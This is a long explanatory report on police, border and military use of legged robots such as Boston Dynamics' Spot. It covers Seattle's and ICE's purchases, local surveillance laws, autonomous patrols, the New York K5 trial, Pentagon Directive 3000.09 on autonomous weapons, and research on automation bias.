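Police seem to like a friendly image of the robots. Seattle's department announced its Spot on 10 November 2026 in a blog post whose title described it as "a whole lot cooler than you can imagine".

### Seattle's purchase

Seattle has one of the stricter American laws on police surveillance. Since 2017, the city council has had to approve a *surveillance impact report*, which reviews a technology's uses and risks, before the city uses that technology. Even so, Seattle police acquired a legged robot without the council discussing it.

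The fullest account is The Seattle Focal's *Seattle Police's $360K Robot Dog Raises Questions About Spending and Surveillance* (2026), an unsigned article on a local news site that cites city records. The robot cost just over $362,000, including about $3,000 for staff. It was part of a $1.2 million package with an $824,000 patrol boat and six communication devices. FEMA paid 75% of the package and the city paid about $304,000. If the same split applied to each item, the city paid about $90,000 for the robot.

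On 14 April 2026 the council voted unanimously to accept millions of dollars in outside funding, including this grant. Members did not mention the robot, which appeared only briefly in the documents. The police had it in time for the football World Cup that summer, but press coverage came in November, after the department's blog post.

The bomb squad's five other robots run on tracks, and some are nearly 20 years old, KIRO 7 reported. Spot fits in an ordinary pickup truck. An operator can drive it from up to a mile away and use it to open a door and put a suspected bomb into a safe container.

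The police gave TechSpot and other outlets three assurances, and they are not equally solid:

- **Weapons.** The police said that Spot cannot be equipped with weapons. The manufacturer forbids it, but it is physically possible, as the art collective MSCHF showed in 2021 with a paintball gun.
- **AI.** The police said that Spot does not use AI to make independent decisions. This is fair if it means decisions about people. The robot's software still does nearly all of the moving.
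- **Facial recognition.** The police said that Spot does not use it. Nothing in the city's published description of the robot contradicts this.

The department has not said how often it has used the robot, why it needs a second one or how it will pay for it. It has said only that the machine fills "critical gaps" in detecting dangerous objects and preventing terrorism, without naming the gaps. According to The Seattle Focal, the city's emergency calls about explosions and bomb threats fell from 73 in the first ten months of 2025 to 53 in the same period of 2026. The unit responded to two "critical" bomb threats in 2026, and neither involved an explosive.

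These figures understate the squad's work, because it serves the whole region and also handles chemical and biological alarms. The police foundation, a charity that raises money for the department, puts the total at about 200 incidents a year. That might justify one Spot, but it is harder to see why it would justify two, at a combined cost of almost $750,000, when the police will not say how often they use the first.

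### What counts as a material change

In Seattle, city staff who want technology that is not already standard must submit an assessment before buying it. The city's technology department uses the assessment to decide whether the item is surveillance technology, which broadly means technology whose main purpose is to observe or analyse identifiable people in a way likely to raise concerns about civil liberties or racial equity. If the item qualifies and no exemption applies, the council must approve an impact report.

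If an approved report already covers the same kind of technology, the city needs a new council decision only for a *material change*, which its policy defines as including new capabilities and uses that are not in the report. Staff therefore compare the new device with the report, without considering how intrusive the device is. The more broadly the police wrote the report, the less counts as a change.

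Seattle Information Technology's *2026 Second Quarter Surveillance Technology Determination Report* (2026) records that staff treated Spot as surveillance technology because it collects data that could identify people. They also found that the robot fell under an existing report and made no material change. The entry links to legislation that apparently concerns the police's remotely operated vehicles, which the council approved in 2023. Staff did not record which of Spot's capabilities they compared with those of the older robots.

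The finding is defensible for a bomb squad that drives the robot by remote control, because its older robots also carry cameras into buildings and move objects. Grouping Spot with other robots also makes more sense than New York's decision to group Digidog with cameras on poles. And Seattle's council had at least approved the earlier report, a vote that New York's law does not require.

The published finding is weak because it gives no reasons. Staff used the same sentence for all eleven police requests that fell under existing reports that quarter. For two of the others, a GPS tracker and a hidden recording device, they at least noted that the new item replaced an old one. Spot can follow recorded routes by itself, which an older bomb robot almost certainly cannot. If the 2023 report describes only robots that an officer drives, a switch to unsupervised routes should count as a new use and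 go to the council. That would depend on the police reporting the change.

The rule has led to further review of other technologies. In June 2025 the council adopted a material change to the report on police tracking devices. In the same quarter as the Spot finding, staff decided that the fire department's new drones needed their own impact report, although the drones would not record video or identify individuals. The police robot did not need a new report because a suitable one already existed.

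The accounts disagree on the timing. The police said the council approved the money after a privacy and security review, but The Seattle Focal dates the review to 17 April, three days after the vote. The published entry may explain part of the conflict, because it describes the purchase of "an additional" Spot beyond the one bought with the port grant. It may therefore concern the second robot, and staff may have reviewed the first one earlier. If so, the police were already arranging for a second robot about seven months before they introduced the first to the public.

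The council would in any case have heard about the review late, because the technology department has until 30 days after each quarter ends to send council members its list of decisions. For a review finished on 17 April, the deadline was 30 July, after the World Cup had ended. A council that wanted a say on particular machines would need either to see the list before the purchase or to have a rule that any new type of robot counts as a material change.

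### The ICE purchase

On 27 August 2026 the Department of Homeland Security published a forecast that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that detains and deports immigrants, would buy $1 million to $2 million worth of Spot robots. *ICE Plans to Spends Millions on Boston Dynamics Dog Robots* (Cox, 2026) reported the forecast the next day. The stated purpose was "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that might endanger staff. According to ABC News' *ICE plans to purchase robot dogs* (2026), the notice also mentioned border and infrastructure security.

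Soon after the forecast, on 25 September, ICE signed a $1,304,296 order with RADeCO, a Connecticut distributor that also makes the version of Spot that Seattle bought, according to *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company* (Wriston and Chapin, 2026). The order was for four robots at about $326,000 each, almost exactly what Wichita paid. RADeCO's version, called Cerberus, adds thermal cameras, long-range radio and software for detecting chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards.

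ICE invited no competing bids, and the purchase never appeared on the government's website for contract opportunities. ICE used a rule that lets an agency deal with a single company when only that company can meet its needs. The justification is partly circular, because a buyer that asks for Spot by name will find few sellers. The forecast gave the public about four weeks' notice, but Popa (2026) observed in *ICE wants a fleet of Boston Dynamics robot dogs* that almost nobody reads the database where it appeared.

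The forecast listed several ordinary uses for such a robot: checking for dangerous gas, inspecting unexploded munitions and suspicious packages, and exploring underground spaces. Terpstra (2026), in *New records detail ICE's plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'*, gives tunnels at the southern border as an example. Sending a robot into a smuggling tunnel is sensible because the tunnel may be unstable or short of air.

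Critics fear that ICE will use the robots in immigration raids. According to TechSpot's *Boston Dynamics' Spot robot dogs could soon be working with ICE* (2026), a senior homeland security official told NBC News that the robots would not apprehend or arrest anyone. ICE said that the main user would be Homeland Security Investigations, its criminal investigation branch, and not the branch that carries out deportations. Boston Dynamics went further and said it was false that the robots would support detentions or deportations.

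The official's denial is easy to accept but settles little. Spot cannot arrest anyone, but it can support an arrest by opening a door and finding the person behind it, as in Hyannis. ICE said "primarily", which leaves room for other users, and the order names the Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs. Boston Dynamics made the broadest statement, but the company's published terms do not support it. They forbid weapons, harm and intimidation, but have no clause against searching a house for someone ICE wants to deport. Unless the contract with ICE contains such a clause, the company's statement is only a prediction of how ICE will behave.

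### What local rules cannot reach

The rules in New York, California and Seattle do not bind ICE. Seattle's police need a council-approved report covering their Spot, but federal agents could take a nearly identical robot from the same distributor into a Seattle house without asking the city. A resident who saw the robot go in might not know which rules applied.

Local law still has a little influence over ICE's use of the robots. San Francisco's officers could not simply join an ICE operation that used a Spot, because California's law covers joint deployments. The Constitution's limits on searches also apply to federal agents. But no local official can demand to see ICE's deployment records or vote to withdraw the robots, and the city has no yearly review at which to object. Only Congress and the department have that kind of power.

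Opponents have therefore turned to the manufacturer. In early September, nearly 300 Boston Dynamics employees, about a fifth of the staff, signed an internal petition asking the company to cancel the sale, according to International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* (2026). They wrote that they could not be proud of their work when an agency that "brutalizes civilians" was using it. Almost half signed anonymously. Amanda McMaster, then interim chief executive, replied that the company stood by the sale and asked employees to accept the decision even if they disagreed.

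Campaigners have also appealed to the state government. Their statement, *Boston Dynamics, Pull the Plug*, asks Massachusetts to withdraw a $25 million tax credit from the company, about 19 times the value of the ICE order. The credit gives the state leverage over the company that it lacks over ICE. Some of the statement's claims are less well supported, such as that the robots can attack people with toxic irritants. The Cerberus package as RADeCO describes it includes no sprayer, although the Canadian robot that ICE already owns can release smoke.

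The public may still be able to read what ICE's rules allow its robots to do inside a home, because Boston Dynamics' terms require American police buyers to publish their rules for the robot. This depends on whether the company applies the requirement to ICE and to sales through a distributor. If it does not, the largest law enforcement order described here has weaker publication requirements than a city bomb squad's order for a single robot.

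## Patrols without a driver, 2022 to 2026

Most police robots stay in a van or a station until an emergency, when an officer steers them to it. Border agencies, armed forces and private companies have also tried using robots to walk the same route every night and report anything unusual. The main reason for buying a robot for these patrols is that nobody has to steer it. This also weakens any promise that a human is in control, because the person responsible may be in another building and watching several robots.

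### How a robot follows a route

While a person drives Spot along a patrol route for the first time, the robot records a *waypoint* about every two metres, according to Boston Dynamics' *Components of Navigation*. A waypoint is a place on the map, stored with the sensor data that the robot collected there. *Edges* link the waypoints. Each edge stores the position of one waypoint relative to another and any instructions for getting there, such as a speed limit or the stairs mode. The operator can attach tasks to waypoints, such as photographing a gate.

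To repeat the route, the robot has to work out where it is on the map, which engineers call *localisation*. The printed marker at the start of each route gives it a first position. It then compares its sensor readings with the data stored at the waypoints to keep correcting its estimate. This works indoors, where satellite positioning usually fails. It works less well in places with few features to compare, and Boston Dynamics' *GraphNav Initialization* calls for printed markers there too. According to Boston Dynamics' *Autonomy*, a map recorded by one robot can be replayed by any other in the customer's fleet, so a person needs to walk the route only once.

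The rest needs very little staff time. Management software can start a patrol at a set hour, and the robot walks back to a dock to charge. According to The Robot Report, on a long route it can now recharge at the nearest dock along the way and continue. With the January 2026 security patrol feature, the robot alerts a guard to anyone it detects, but it does not follow them or ask what they are doing.

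That release also lets robots open automatic doors, and Boston Dynamics reported that robots belonging to 18 test customers had already opened 2,500 of them. The feature also works on doors with access control once the site has integrated it, so a patrol robot may have the equivalent of a staff badge. The release also lets staff put up a printed marker on the route that sends the robot back to its dock or makes it sit down indefinitely. Staff can therefore stop a robot without a tablet, though an intruder with a copy of the marker could perhaps do the same.

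A patrol like this can easily miss an intruder. Suppose a robot walks a one-kilometre route once an hour at its top speed of 1.6 metres a second, and its cameras can pick out a person 20 metres ahead or behind. Each spot is in view for about 25 seconds an hour, so an intruder who needs two minutes to cut a fence has about a 4% chance of being in view. If the robot walked lap after lap, the chance would rise to about 23%, but only while the battery lasted. A fixed camera with similar software would watch the spot all night. The robot, however, can cover places that have no cameras, look behind things, and be seen by would-be intruders.

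### One guard, several robots

The financial case depends on how many robots one person watches. American security officers earn about $40,000 a year on average, according to government figures cited in 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. That is about $19 an hour. In 2023 New York leased a wheeled patrol robot, the K5, for $9 an hour. If every robot needs its own guard, a patrol costs about $28 an hour instead of $19. With two robots per guard, each patrol costs about $18.50 an hour, which saves almost nothing. With ten, it costs about $11.

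The American security company Asylon offers robot patrols for sites such as construction yards. Its DroneDog is a Spot with extra security equipment. When the battery runs low, the robot walks into a weatherproof plastic shelter to charge, according to Electrek's *They took r jobs new DroneDog robot security guard gets to work* (2026). Asylon says that analysts at an operations centre monitor the robots around the clock and can intervene, escalate and direct the response. The company also logs every mission. In an early test at a warehouse company's site, an operator walked behind the robot with a tablet, according to the security professionals' association ASIS International.

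Moving that person from behind the robot to a distant screen changes the job. Suppose one analyst watches ten robots, each robot sends two alerts an hour, and each alert takes three minutes to check. Checking alerts would fill the whole hour, and while the analyst checked one, nobody would be watching the other nine robots. The company could fairly say that a human is on the loop for all ten, since the analyst could stop any of them. In practice, though, the analyst would usually learn of a problem only if the robot's software raised an alert, and it might not raise one if the robot knocked over someone it had not detected.

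A buyer can find out whether this is a real problem by asking how many robots there are per analyst and how many alerts per robot. Neither figure is a technical secret, and a city could write a maximum into its contract.

### Deserts, air bases and a resort

In February 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security announced that it had been testing legged robots for Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The department's research directorate had worked with Ghost Robotics for about two and a half years. The robots weighed about 45 kg and carried 9 kg of cameras and sensors up hills and over rocks near El Paso, Texas. Soldier Systems published a copy of the announcement as *Robot Dogs Take Another Step Towards Deployment at the Border*.

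The testers gave the robot more autonomy in the desert than in a house. In a mock house with people playing potentially hostile occupants, an operator drove it through the hallways and up the stairs. In the desert, it went on simulated sentry duty alone, by day and by night, turning at preset GPS waypoints and then returning to base. This division is sensible because a desert circuit has fewer obstacles and fewer people to hurt than a house.

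The harder problem in the desert is interpreting an alert. On a fenced site at night, anyone the robot detects probably shouldn't be there. Near the border, the person might be a smuggler, a migrant in need of water, a rancher or a hiker, and a robot that detects only "a person" cannot distinguish them. The robot saves agents some walking in the heat, but they would still have to drive out and look, or fly a drone over.

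Some Democrats and campaigners opposed the project because they thought the border was already too militarized, according to Axios' *U.S. testing robot dogs to help patrol the border* (2022). EFF called the robots a threat to civil liberties but noted that they were not yet in the field. The department promised further work in its announcement but gave no date for deployment. Its later El Paso trial, described in Newsroom America's *DHS Tests Robot Dog and Wireless Networks to Extend First Responders' Reach* (2026), tested a remote-controlled Spot for use in buildings and on suspected bombs, so it does not show whether the desert patrols went ahead.

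Military bases suit patrol robots better than public places do, because they are fenced and closed to the public. Ghost Robotics' machines have patrolled Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida, according to a photo caption in TechYes' *US robot dogs border patrol DHS tests Ghost Robotics*. Like the company's other patrol robots, they presumably sent alerts to a human guard.

Mar-a-Lago, Donald Trump's resort in Florida, is also closed to the public. Videos of a Spot patrolling there for the Secret Service spread widely in 2024, according to ABC News. Viewers cannot tell from the videos whether the robot was following a recorded route or an officer was controlling it with a tablet from out of view.

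### Robots at the World Cup

The 2026 football World Cup brought patrol robots to a much larger public. FIFA used four Spots, according to Hyundai, the carmaker that owns most of Boston Dynamics. They patrolled the perimeters of the broadcast centre in Dallas and the stadium that served New York and New Jersey. Hyundai described the patrols as autonomous. Boston Dynamics wrote in *See Spot in action as it supports event security teams* (2026) that the robots passed their findings to trained staff "for final review".

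The municipal police in Guadalupe, the suburb of Monterrey that contains one of Mexico's World Cup stadiums, formed a unit called K9-X with four unarmed robots, upgraded Unitree Go2s. Officers were to use them to watch, listen and make announcements. The robots cost about 2.5 million pesos, or €122,300, according to heise online's *FIFA World Cup 2026*. That is roughly €30,600 each for a model that Unitree lists at $1,600, so most of the money must have gone on upgrades, equipment or the supplier's margin.

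Guadalupe's police drove the robots themselves and did not let them patrol alone, according to the news aggregator Particle.news' *Guadalupe Deploys Robot Dogs for Estadio BBVA Security*. Police first used them live at a club match before the World Cup, where the robots patrolled outside the stadium, covered entrances and inspected the undersides of vehicles, a task that suits a machine about knee-high. The stadium hosted four World Cup matches in June 2026, according to Mexico News Daily's *Robot dog pack will guard fans at Monterrey’s World Cup stadium* (2026).

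Some reports claimed that the American robots, Spots at World Cup sites, were scanning faces, and Boston Dynamics replied that they could not, according to *Robot Dogs at the World Cup* (Batty, 2026). Batty, a robotics engineer at the University of Liverpool, argues that robots at large events should look for conditions and not identities. Staff need to know that a gate is overcrowded or that someone has left a bag behind, which doesn't require identifying anyone. He cites Singapore, where a Spot estimated visitor numbers in a park in 2020, during the pandemic, and the government said it would collect no personal data.

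His distinction is useful, but it doesn't fit a security patrol perfectly. An alert with a photograph of a person beside a fence is about a condition, that somebody is there, but the photograph also shows who it is, and a guard or another program can identify the person later. A rule that bans facial recognition only on the robot would allow this.

Events can also watch for such conditions without robots. At the 2024 Paris Olympics, France allowed software to flag crowd surges, abandoned objects and fires in ordinary video, and human operators reviewed the alerts. Robots are most useful where there are no cameras, or where somebody would otherwise have to walk up to a suspicious bag. Their authority is also limited. In August 2026 China deployed robot traffic police that could do nearly everything except stop people, according to The Next Web's *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs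 without running a competition* (2026).

### The K5 in Times Square

New York ran the clearest public test of a police patrol robot, although the robot had wheels rather than legs. The K5, made by the California company Knightscope, is about 1.6 metres tall, weighs 180 kg and moves at up to 4.8 km/h. It can recharge itself and carries four wide-angle cameras, an infrared camera and 16 microphones.

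Mayor Eric Adams launched the trial at the Times Square subway station on 22 September 2023. The K5 would work from midnight to 6 a.m. for two months, stay off the platforms, and spend its first two weeks learning the station's layout. An officer would accompany it at all times. Passengers could press a button on the robot to speak to a person. Adams stressed the price of $9 an hour, "below minimum wage", according to the New York City Mayor's Office's *Transcript Mayor Adams Makes Public Safety Related Announcement*.

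A reporter asked where the savings came from if police officers had to walk with the robot. Adams replied that the officers were there only for the trial, mainly to answer the public's questions, and that the K5 would then go on "solo patrol". The reporter had a point about the trial itself, because the robot cost $54 for six hours a night and the officers' pay came on top of that. An officer's pay for the same six hours would be about $230, based on private guards earning about half of what police officers do.

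The police wrote the deployment plan two weeks after the trial began. The New York City Department of Investigation found that the plan set a fixed route along a passageway between the Seventh Avenue line and an office tower, with the police department's technical unit supervising. The police department's published camera policy required officers to ask a specialist unit each time they wanted to use such a device, and a supervisor had to approve the request. The K5 went out every night on a single approval from the Chief of Transit. This exposed a flaw in the policy, because approval for each use makes sense for a robot sent to a siege, but a regular patrol has no separate occasion to prompt a request.

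The published description was also wrong in places. Adams had promised that the K5 would not record audio, but the robot kept both video and sound for 30 days, according to the inspector general's account of the policy. The police said they knew of no health or safety issues, although a K5 had run into a toddler at a Californian shopping centre in 2016, another had driven into a fountain in Washington in 2017, and the press had covered both incidents.

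The trial ended in February 2024, and the robot went into an empty shop in the station. A security officer who worked there told The New York Times that he had rarely seen it away from its charger and that the police would "never let it do anything", according to Popular Science's *NYPD retires big, egg-shaped subway surveillance robot*. Officers escorted it partly to stop people from vandalising it. Audacy's *NYPD robot ends patrol of Times Square subway station* confirmed that the K5 had never patrolled alone. City Hall said at the time that it was considering where to use the robot next, but the police told the inspector general that they had no plans to use it again.

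The inspector general received no results from the trial, so the public paid for a test and learned very little from it. Because an officer always accompanied the robot, the trial did not test whether it could save officers' time, which is what Adams wanted. The police could easily have run a fair trial by putting the K5 out on randomly chosen nights, comparing thefts, assaults and calls for help with those on other nights, and counting how often an officer had to step in. That count would have shown whether the robot could realistically patrol alone.

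### Why other patrols ended

Other security robots have not done much better. Proof News, a non-profit outlet working with 404 Media, found at least 21 deployments since 2015, at least 13 of which had ended. Knightscope had the most contracts and most of the cancellations. The true share of deployments that ended may be lower, because the reporters relied on news articles and replies from customers, and cancellations are more newsworthy than routine patrols.

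The city of Dublin, Ohio, ended a two-year trial of a Knightscope robot in a park after less than ten months because it had not identified any crimes or led to a ticket or an arrest. The robot may have been useless, it may have kept criminals away, or the park may have had little crime to begin with. San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 and declined to lease it for $21,000 a year. The robot struggled to scan badges and find its way around, and it was slow to respond when a door alarm sounded. In Salem, Oregon, complaints about a car park fell sharply after the city switched off its three patrol robots. The police attributed the drop either to new traffic-calming measures or to a lasting effect of the patrols.

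Legs would solve few of these problems. A legged robot could use the stairs at an airport, but it would still need to read the badge and find the right door. Knightscope has responded by buying a company that supplies human guards. Its chief executive, William Santana Li, said that neither technology nor people could do everything and that "the combination can be very powerful". He is probably right, but this approach gives up the original promise of a robot that works alone.

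### Giving a robot instructions in words

A robot on a recorded route goes where a person once guided it, so its path is predictable and a police force could publish the map. Language models would remove this limit, because an operator could type "check whether anyone is behind the warehouse" and let the software choose the path and what to photograph. The Gemini model added to Spot in April 2026 was a step in this direction.

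A patrol robot's success rate should be measured over the whole mission, not for each step. If a model carries out each step correctly 95% of the time and a mission has ten independent steps, it completes only about 60% of missions without an error. To complete 99% of them without an error, it would need to get each step right 99.9% of the time. A robot that notices a mistake and tries again will do better than this calculation suggests, while one that faces something unfamiliar will do worse. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI decision systems do well in narrow circumstances but can perform "miserably" outside their training data. This matters for patrols because most nights are routine, but the police want the robot for the nights when something unusual happens.

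A police force that tried this would also find it harder to tell the public what the robot may do. Residents can check a rule such as "It walks this route and photographs anyone it detects", but they cannot check "It does what the operator asks" unless the police publish the requests. A city could reasonably allow typed instructions for inspecting an empty building and require recorded routes wherever members of the public are present.

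Security researchers have also found flaws in commercial legged robots, and these matter more on a patrol with no driver to notice the robot behaving strangely.

### An update that removes the driver

The rules described so far mostly assume that a police force will ask permission or notify someone when it decides to buy a robot, but a software update can add abilities without a purchase. Suppose a city police force owns a Spot that the city knows as a remote-controlled robot for sieges and suspected bombs. Staff install the January 2026 update, which lets the robot patrol alone and send alerts when it detects people. Two months later, thieves break into the city's vehicle depot. A supervisor has an officer record a route along the depot fence, and the robot then walks it every night while a desk officer across town receives the alerts.

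In New York this patrol would conflict with the robot policy of February 2026 in three ways. The policy bans routine patrol, commits the police to having a trained operator at the scene direct the robot throughout, and rules out keeping video or sensor data, whereas the patrol software photographs anyone it detects. The police would have to publish an addendum, though when they would have to do so is disputable. Both new uses and enhancements require one, and a feature that arrives in an update is arguably an enhancement from the day the police install it.

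Critics could go further and call a robot that patrols alone a new and distinct technology, which would need its own policy, 90 days' notice and public comment. The K5 weakens that argument, because it was fully autonomous and the inspector general accepted an addendum for it in 2024. But the same report would allow the police to group tools in one policy only if they are similar in both capability and manner of use, and the same robot is used differently with a driver than without one. By that standard the critics have the better argument, particularly since the council tightened the law in 2025.

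Police in a Californian city would need a vote by the elected council before the first patrol, because the law covers new uses of approved equipment. This clearly applies in Los Angeles, where the approved uses are a list of emergencies that does not include patrolling a depot fence. Installing the update and testing it on a training ground would probably not need a vote.

Seattle's rule is the strictest on paper. A new capability can count as a material change, which needs a council decision, even before anyone uses it. But the review starts when a department asks to acquire something, and a robot the police already own can be updated without such a request.

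| | When police install the update | Before the first patrol | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Arguably an addendum | An addendum; a full new policy if the patrol robot counts as a distinct technology | The police |
| California | Probably nothing | A public vote, with the draft posted 30 days before the hearing | The elected council |
| Seattle | A review, if the police report the new capability | A council decision, if staff find a material change | City staff, then the council |

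California's rule is the most likely to stop the patrol, because it applies to something the police know they are doing. Seattle's could catch the change earlier, but only if somebody reports a download. New York's would allow the patrol but require public disclosure.

All three cities could deal with the gap cheaply by requiring the police to send the council a list of the new functions in each update, marking those the force has switched off. Manufacturers publish notes with each update. A council that saw "security patrol" on the list in January could ask about it in February, before the break-in at the depot made the patrol look urgent.

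Border agents would not have to send such a list to anyone. When CBP was testing its robots, no federal regulation governed how it could use uncrewed vehicles, whether remotely driven or autonomous, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Regulating Use of Mobile Sentry Devices by U.S. Customs and Border Protection*. Military rules are a poor substitute because they assume that the machines carry weapons and face enemy fighters.

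## What human approval of a shot amounts to, 2023 to 2026

Companies that put guns on legged robots say a person decides when to shoot. The Marine special operations command, which tried such a robot in 2024, said it follows Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. This is a different promise, because the policy does not require a human in the loop when a weapon fires.

Officials, think tanks and world leaders often cite such a requirement anyway, as Horowitz (2025) complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, oversaw the Pentagon office that last rewrote the policy. Even where a person approves every shot, they may exercise very little judgement.

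### What the directive requires

The Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Its central rule is that a weapon with autonomous functions must be designed to let the people in charge of it apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when it uses force.

The directive does not define how much human judgement over the use of force is appropriate. A commander who chooses an area, a time limit and a type of target, and then switches the weapon on, has exercised judgement even if the weapon later selects a particular person by itself. The CNAS (2023) annotated edition notes that the 2023 revision left the wording on appropriate judgement unchanged, and that American diplomats have built their position at the United Nations around it. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed chance to clear up the ambiguity.

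There is a decent argument for keeping the rule vague, since shooting down a missile and shooting into a house call for different amounts of human judgement. But the vagueness also prevents anyone outside the department from showing that a particular weapon breaks the rule.

The definitions are much more exact. An *autonomous weapon system* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If operators can step in and stop it, it is *operator-supervised*, but it still counts as autonomous. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) relates these categories to more familiar terms such as "human in the loop". The table does the same for an armed robot and shows whether senior officials must review each type.

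| How the robot works | Pentagon category | Loop | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator selects each target; software may find, track and time the shot | Semi-autonomous | In | No |
| Software selects drones or other objects attacking a base or vehicle; operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | On | No |
| Software selects people; operator can stop it | Operator-supervised autonomous | On | Yes |
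| Software selects people; nobody can stop it in time | Autonomous | Out | Yes |

### Which armed robots need a senior review

When a review is required, three senior officials must approve the weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. They check, among other things, that it will operate only within the time and place its commander intended, that it has passed realistic tests, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If its software or missions later change substantially, the review starts again. Police buyers have no comparable review when a manufacturer sends an update.

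A rifle mount that finds people and requires an operator's permission avoids the review. The directive lets a semi-autonomous weapon's software time the shot, provided the operator selected the target. An operator could therefore approve a man as a target, and the gun could fire seconds later, when its aim was good. By then the man could have dropped his rifle, or a child could have walked up to him. The directive sets no limit in seconds on this delay, but the engagement must stay within a time consistent with the operator's intentions.

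Under the directive, an operator who approves a whole category has not selected a target. A particular formation of tanks counts as a selected target, but a type of tank does not. By the same reasoning, permission to shoot "anyone with a rifle behind that wall" would probably make the robot an autonomous weapon. A mount would also lose the exemption if it had an additional mode that let it choose its own targets. It therefore matters whether a distributor who advertises that a gun can "operate autonomously" means only that it can search by itself.

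Because of the distinction between objects and people, the confusion over whether the US Army's Lone Wolf robot was meant for shooting at drones also has some legal significance. A legged robot that shot down drones by itself to defend a base would need no senior review if an operator could stop it, but it would need two such reviews if it chose people as targets by itself.

Soldiers could try out an early prototype that picks its own targets before the senior officials had approved it, because "fielding" excludes tests, exercises and experiments, and formal development begins only after a preliminary design review. Other safety and legal rules would still apply. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior officials' review in cases of urgent military need. The directive sets no time limit on a waiver and does not require the department to publish it.

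### What an approval needs

An operator who presses a button has approved the shot in the sense that the gun would not otherwise have fired. For that approval to mean much, the operator needs time to look, some information that doesn't come from the software making the suggestion, training in how that software goes wrong, and the freedom to refuse. His responsibility should also match what he could control.

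The directive's strongest requirements concern training. The armed services must certify that operators can exercise judgement with the system, and teach them its limitations under realistic conditions. The controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the system performs.

It is much weaker on time, for which it sets no minimum. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from an advocacy group, proposes that Congress set a legal minimum decision window for autonomous lethal engagements. A fixed window would suit a robot used against people better than one used against drones. A drone flying at 15 metres a second covers 300 metres in 20 seconds, so a half-minute window would effectively ban shooting at it. Against people, a legged robot's operator can usually wait, because the robot may be the only thing at risk, but this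 doesn't hold when the robot is covering soldiers under fire.

Independent information is the hardest condition for a legged robot to meet, because the operator checks the detector's result by looking at the same camera picture the detector used. If a knee-high robot is standing in long grass at night, neither may be able to distinguish a rifle from a shovel. A view from a drone or a soldier with binoculars would help far more than a second look at the same screen. The directive requires data sources that the relevant personnel can understand and audit, but it does not require more than one.

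Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, but they cannot learn from any design rule what will happen to their careers if they refuse to act on an alert that turns out to be real.

By these tests, the Dallas police's decision to kill Micah Johnson with a bomb-squad robot in 2016 was more genuinely human than many decisions made with a modern gun mount would be. The officers had hours of contact with Johnson and used no software to identify him as a threat. A sergeant objected to the plan, and his colleagues had to persuade him. People still argue about whether the decision was right.

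### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best-known cases of an approval going wrong involve American Patriot batteries, which fire missiles at incoming missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, one shot down a British Tornado jet returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. In both cases the system had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile.

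The British defence ministry's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, published in 2004, found that the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Because the computer had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radar, the crew believed they were the target. The jet's identification signal had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to the headquarters that might have corrected them. They were fully trained, but mostly to recognise generic threats and not to spot false alarms.

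A human was in the loop, since the crew could have held their fire and the machine did not shoot without permission. But they had a minute to decide, a single source of information and training that inclined them to approve the shot.

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's performance in 2005. It described the system as largely automatic, with operators who had learned to trust its software, and recommended more operator involvement and control. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, roughly 4,000 for each enemy missile. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even a very rare identification error will eventually kill someone on your own side.

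### What the experiments found

Psychologists call the crew's problem *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. The largest experiment on it in a military setting, by Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, appeared in *International Studies Quarterly* in 2024. They recruited a representative sample of 9,000 adults from nine countries and asked them to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst before they settled on an answer. Horowitz and Kahn also measured how much each person knew about AI.

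People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Trust also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves and how the researchers described the machine.

The group in the middle is the practical worry, because a short course on a new weapon could plausibly move a recruit from suspicion to overconfidence, which is worse than no change. The participants were members of the public with no military training and nothing at stake, so the curve may differ among soldiers.

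Colin Holbrook and colleagues at the University of California, Merced, tested something closer to the decision to fire in two experiments published in 2024. The researchers first showed participants images of civilians and of the damage drone strikes do, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then saw a rapid series of pictures marked as enemies or civilians, and had to say which group one of the pictures belonged to and whether to fire a missile from a simulated drone. A robot then gave an opinion chosen at random.

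When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their decision in most cases. Their first answers were right about 70% of the time and their final answers about 50%, the level expected from guessing. It was sensible to listen to the robot, since the task was hard and it might have detected something they had missed, but they had no way to find out that its advice was worthless. An operator looking at a single screen may be in the same position.

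A 2025 trial in Pakistan suggests that training may not be enough to stop people from following a machine's bad advice. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases to diagnose with advice from a chatbot. All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73%, while the others scored 85%. The doctors had written cases and more than an hour to work through them, which are much better conditions than a soldier with a tablet has. But the sample was small, and diagnosis is a different skill from recognising a rifle.

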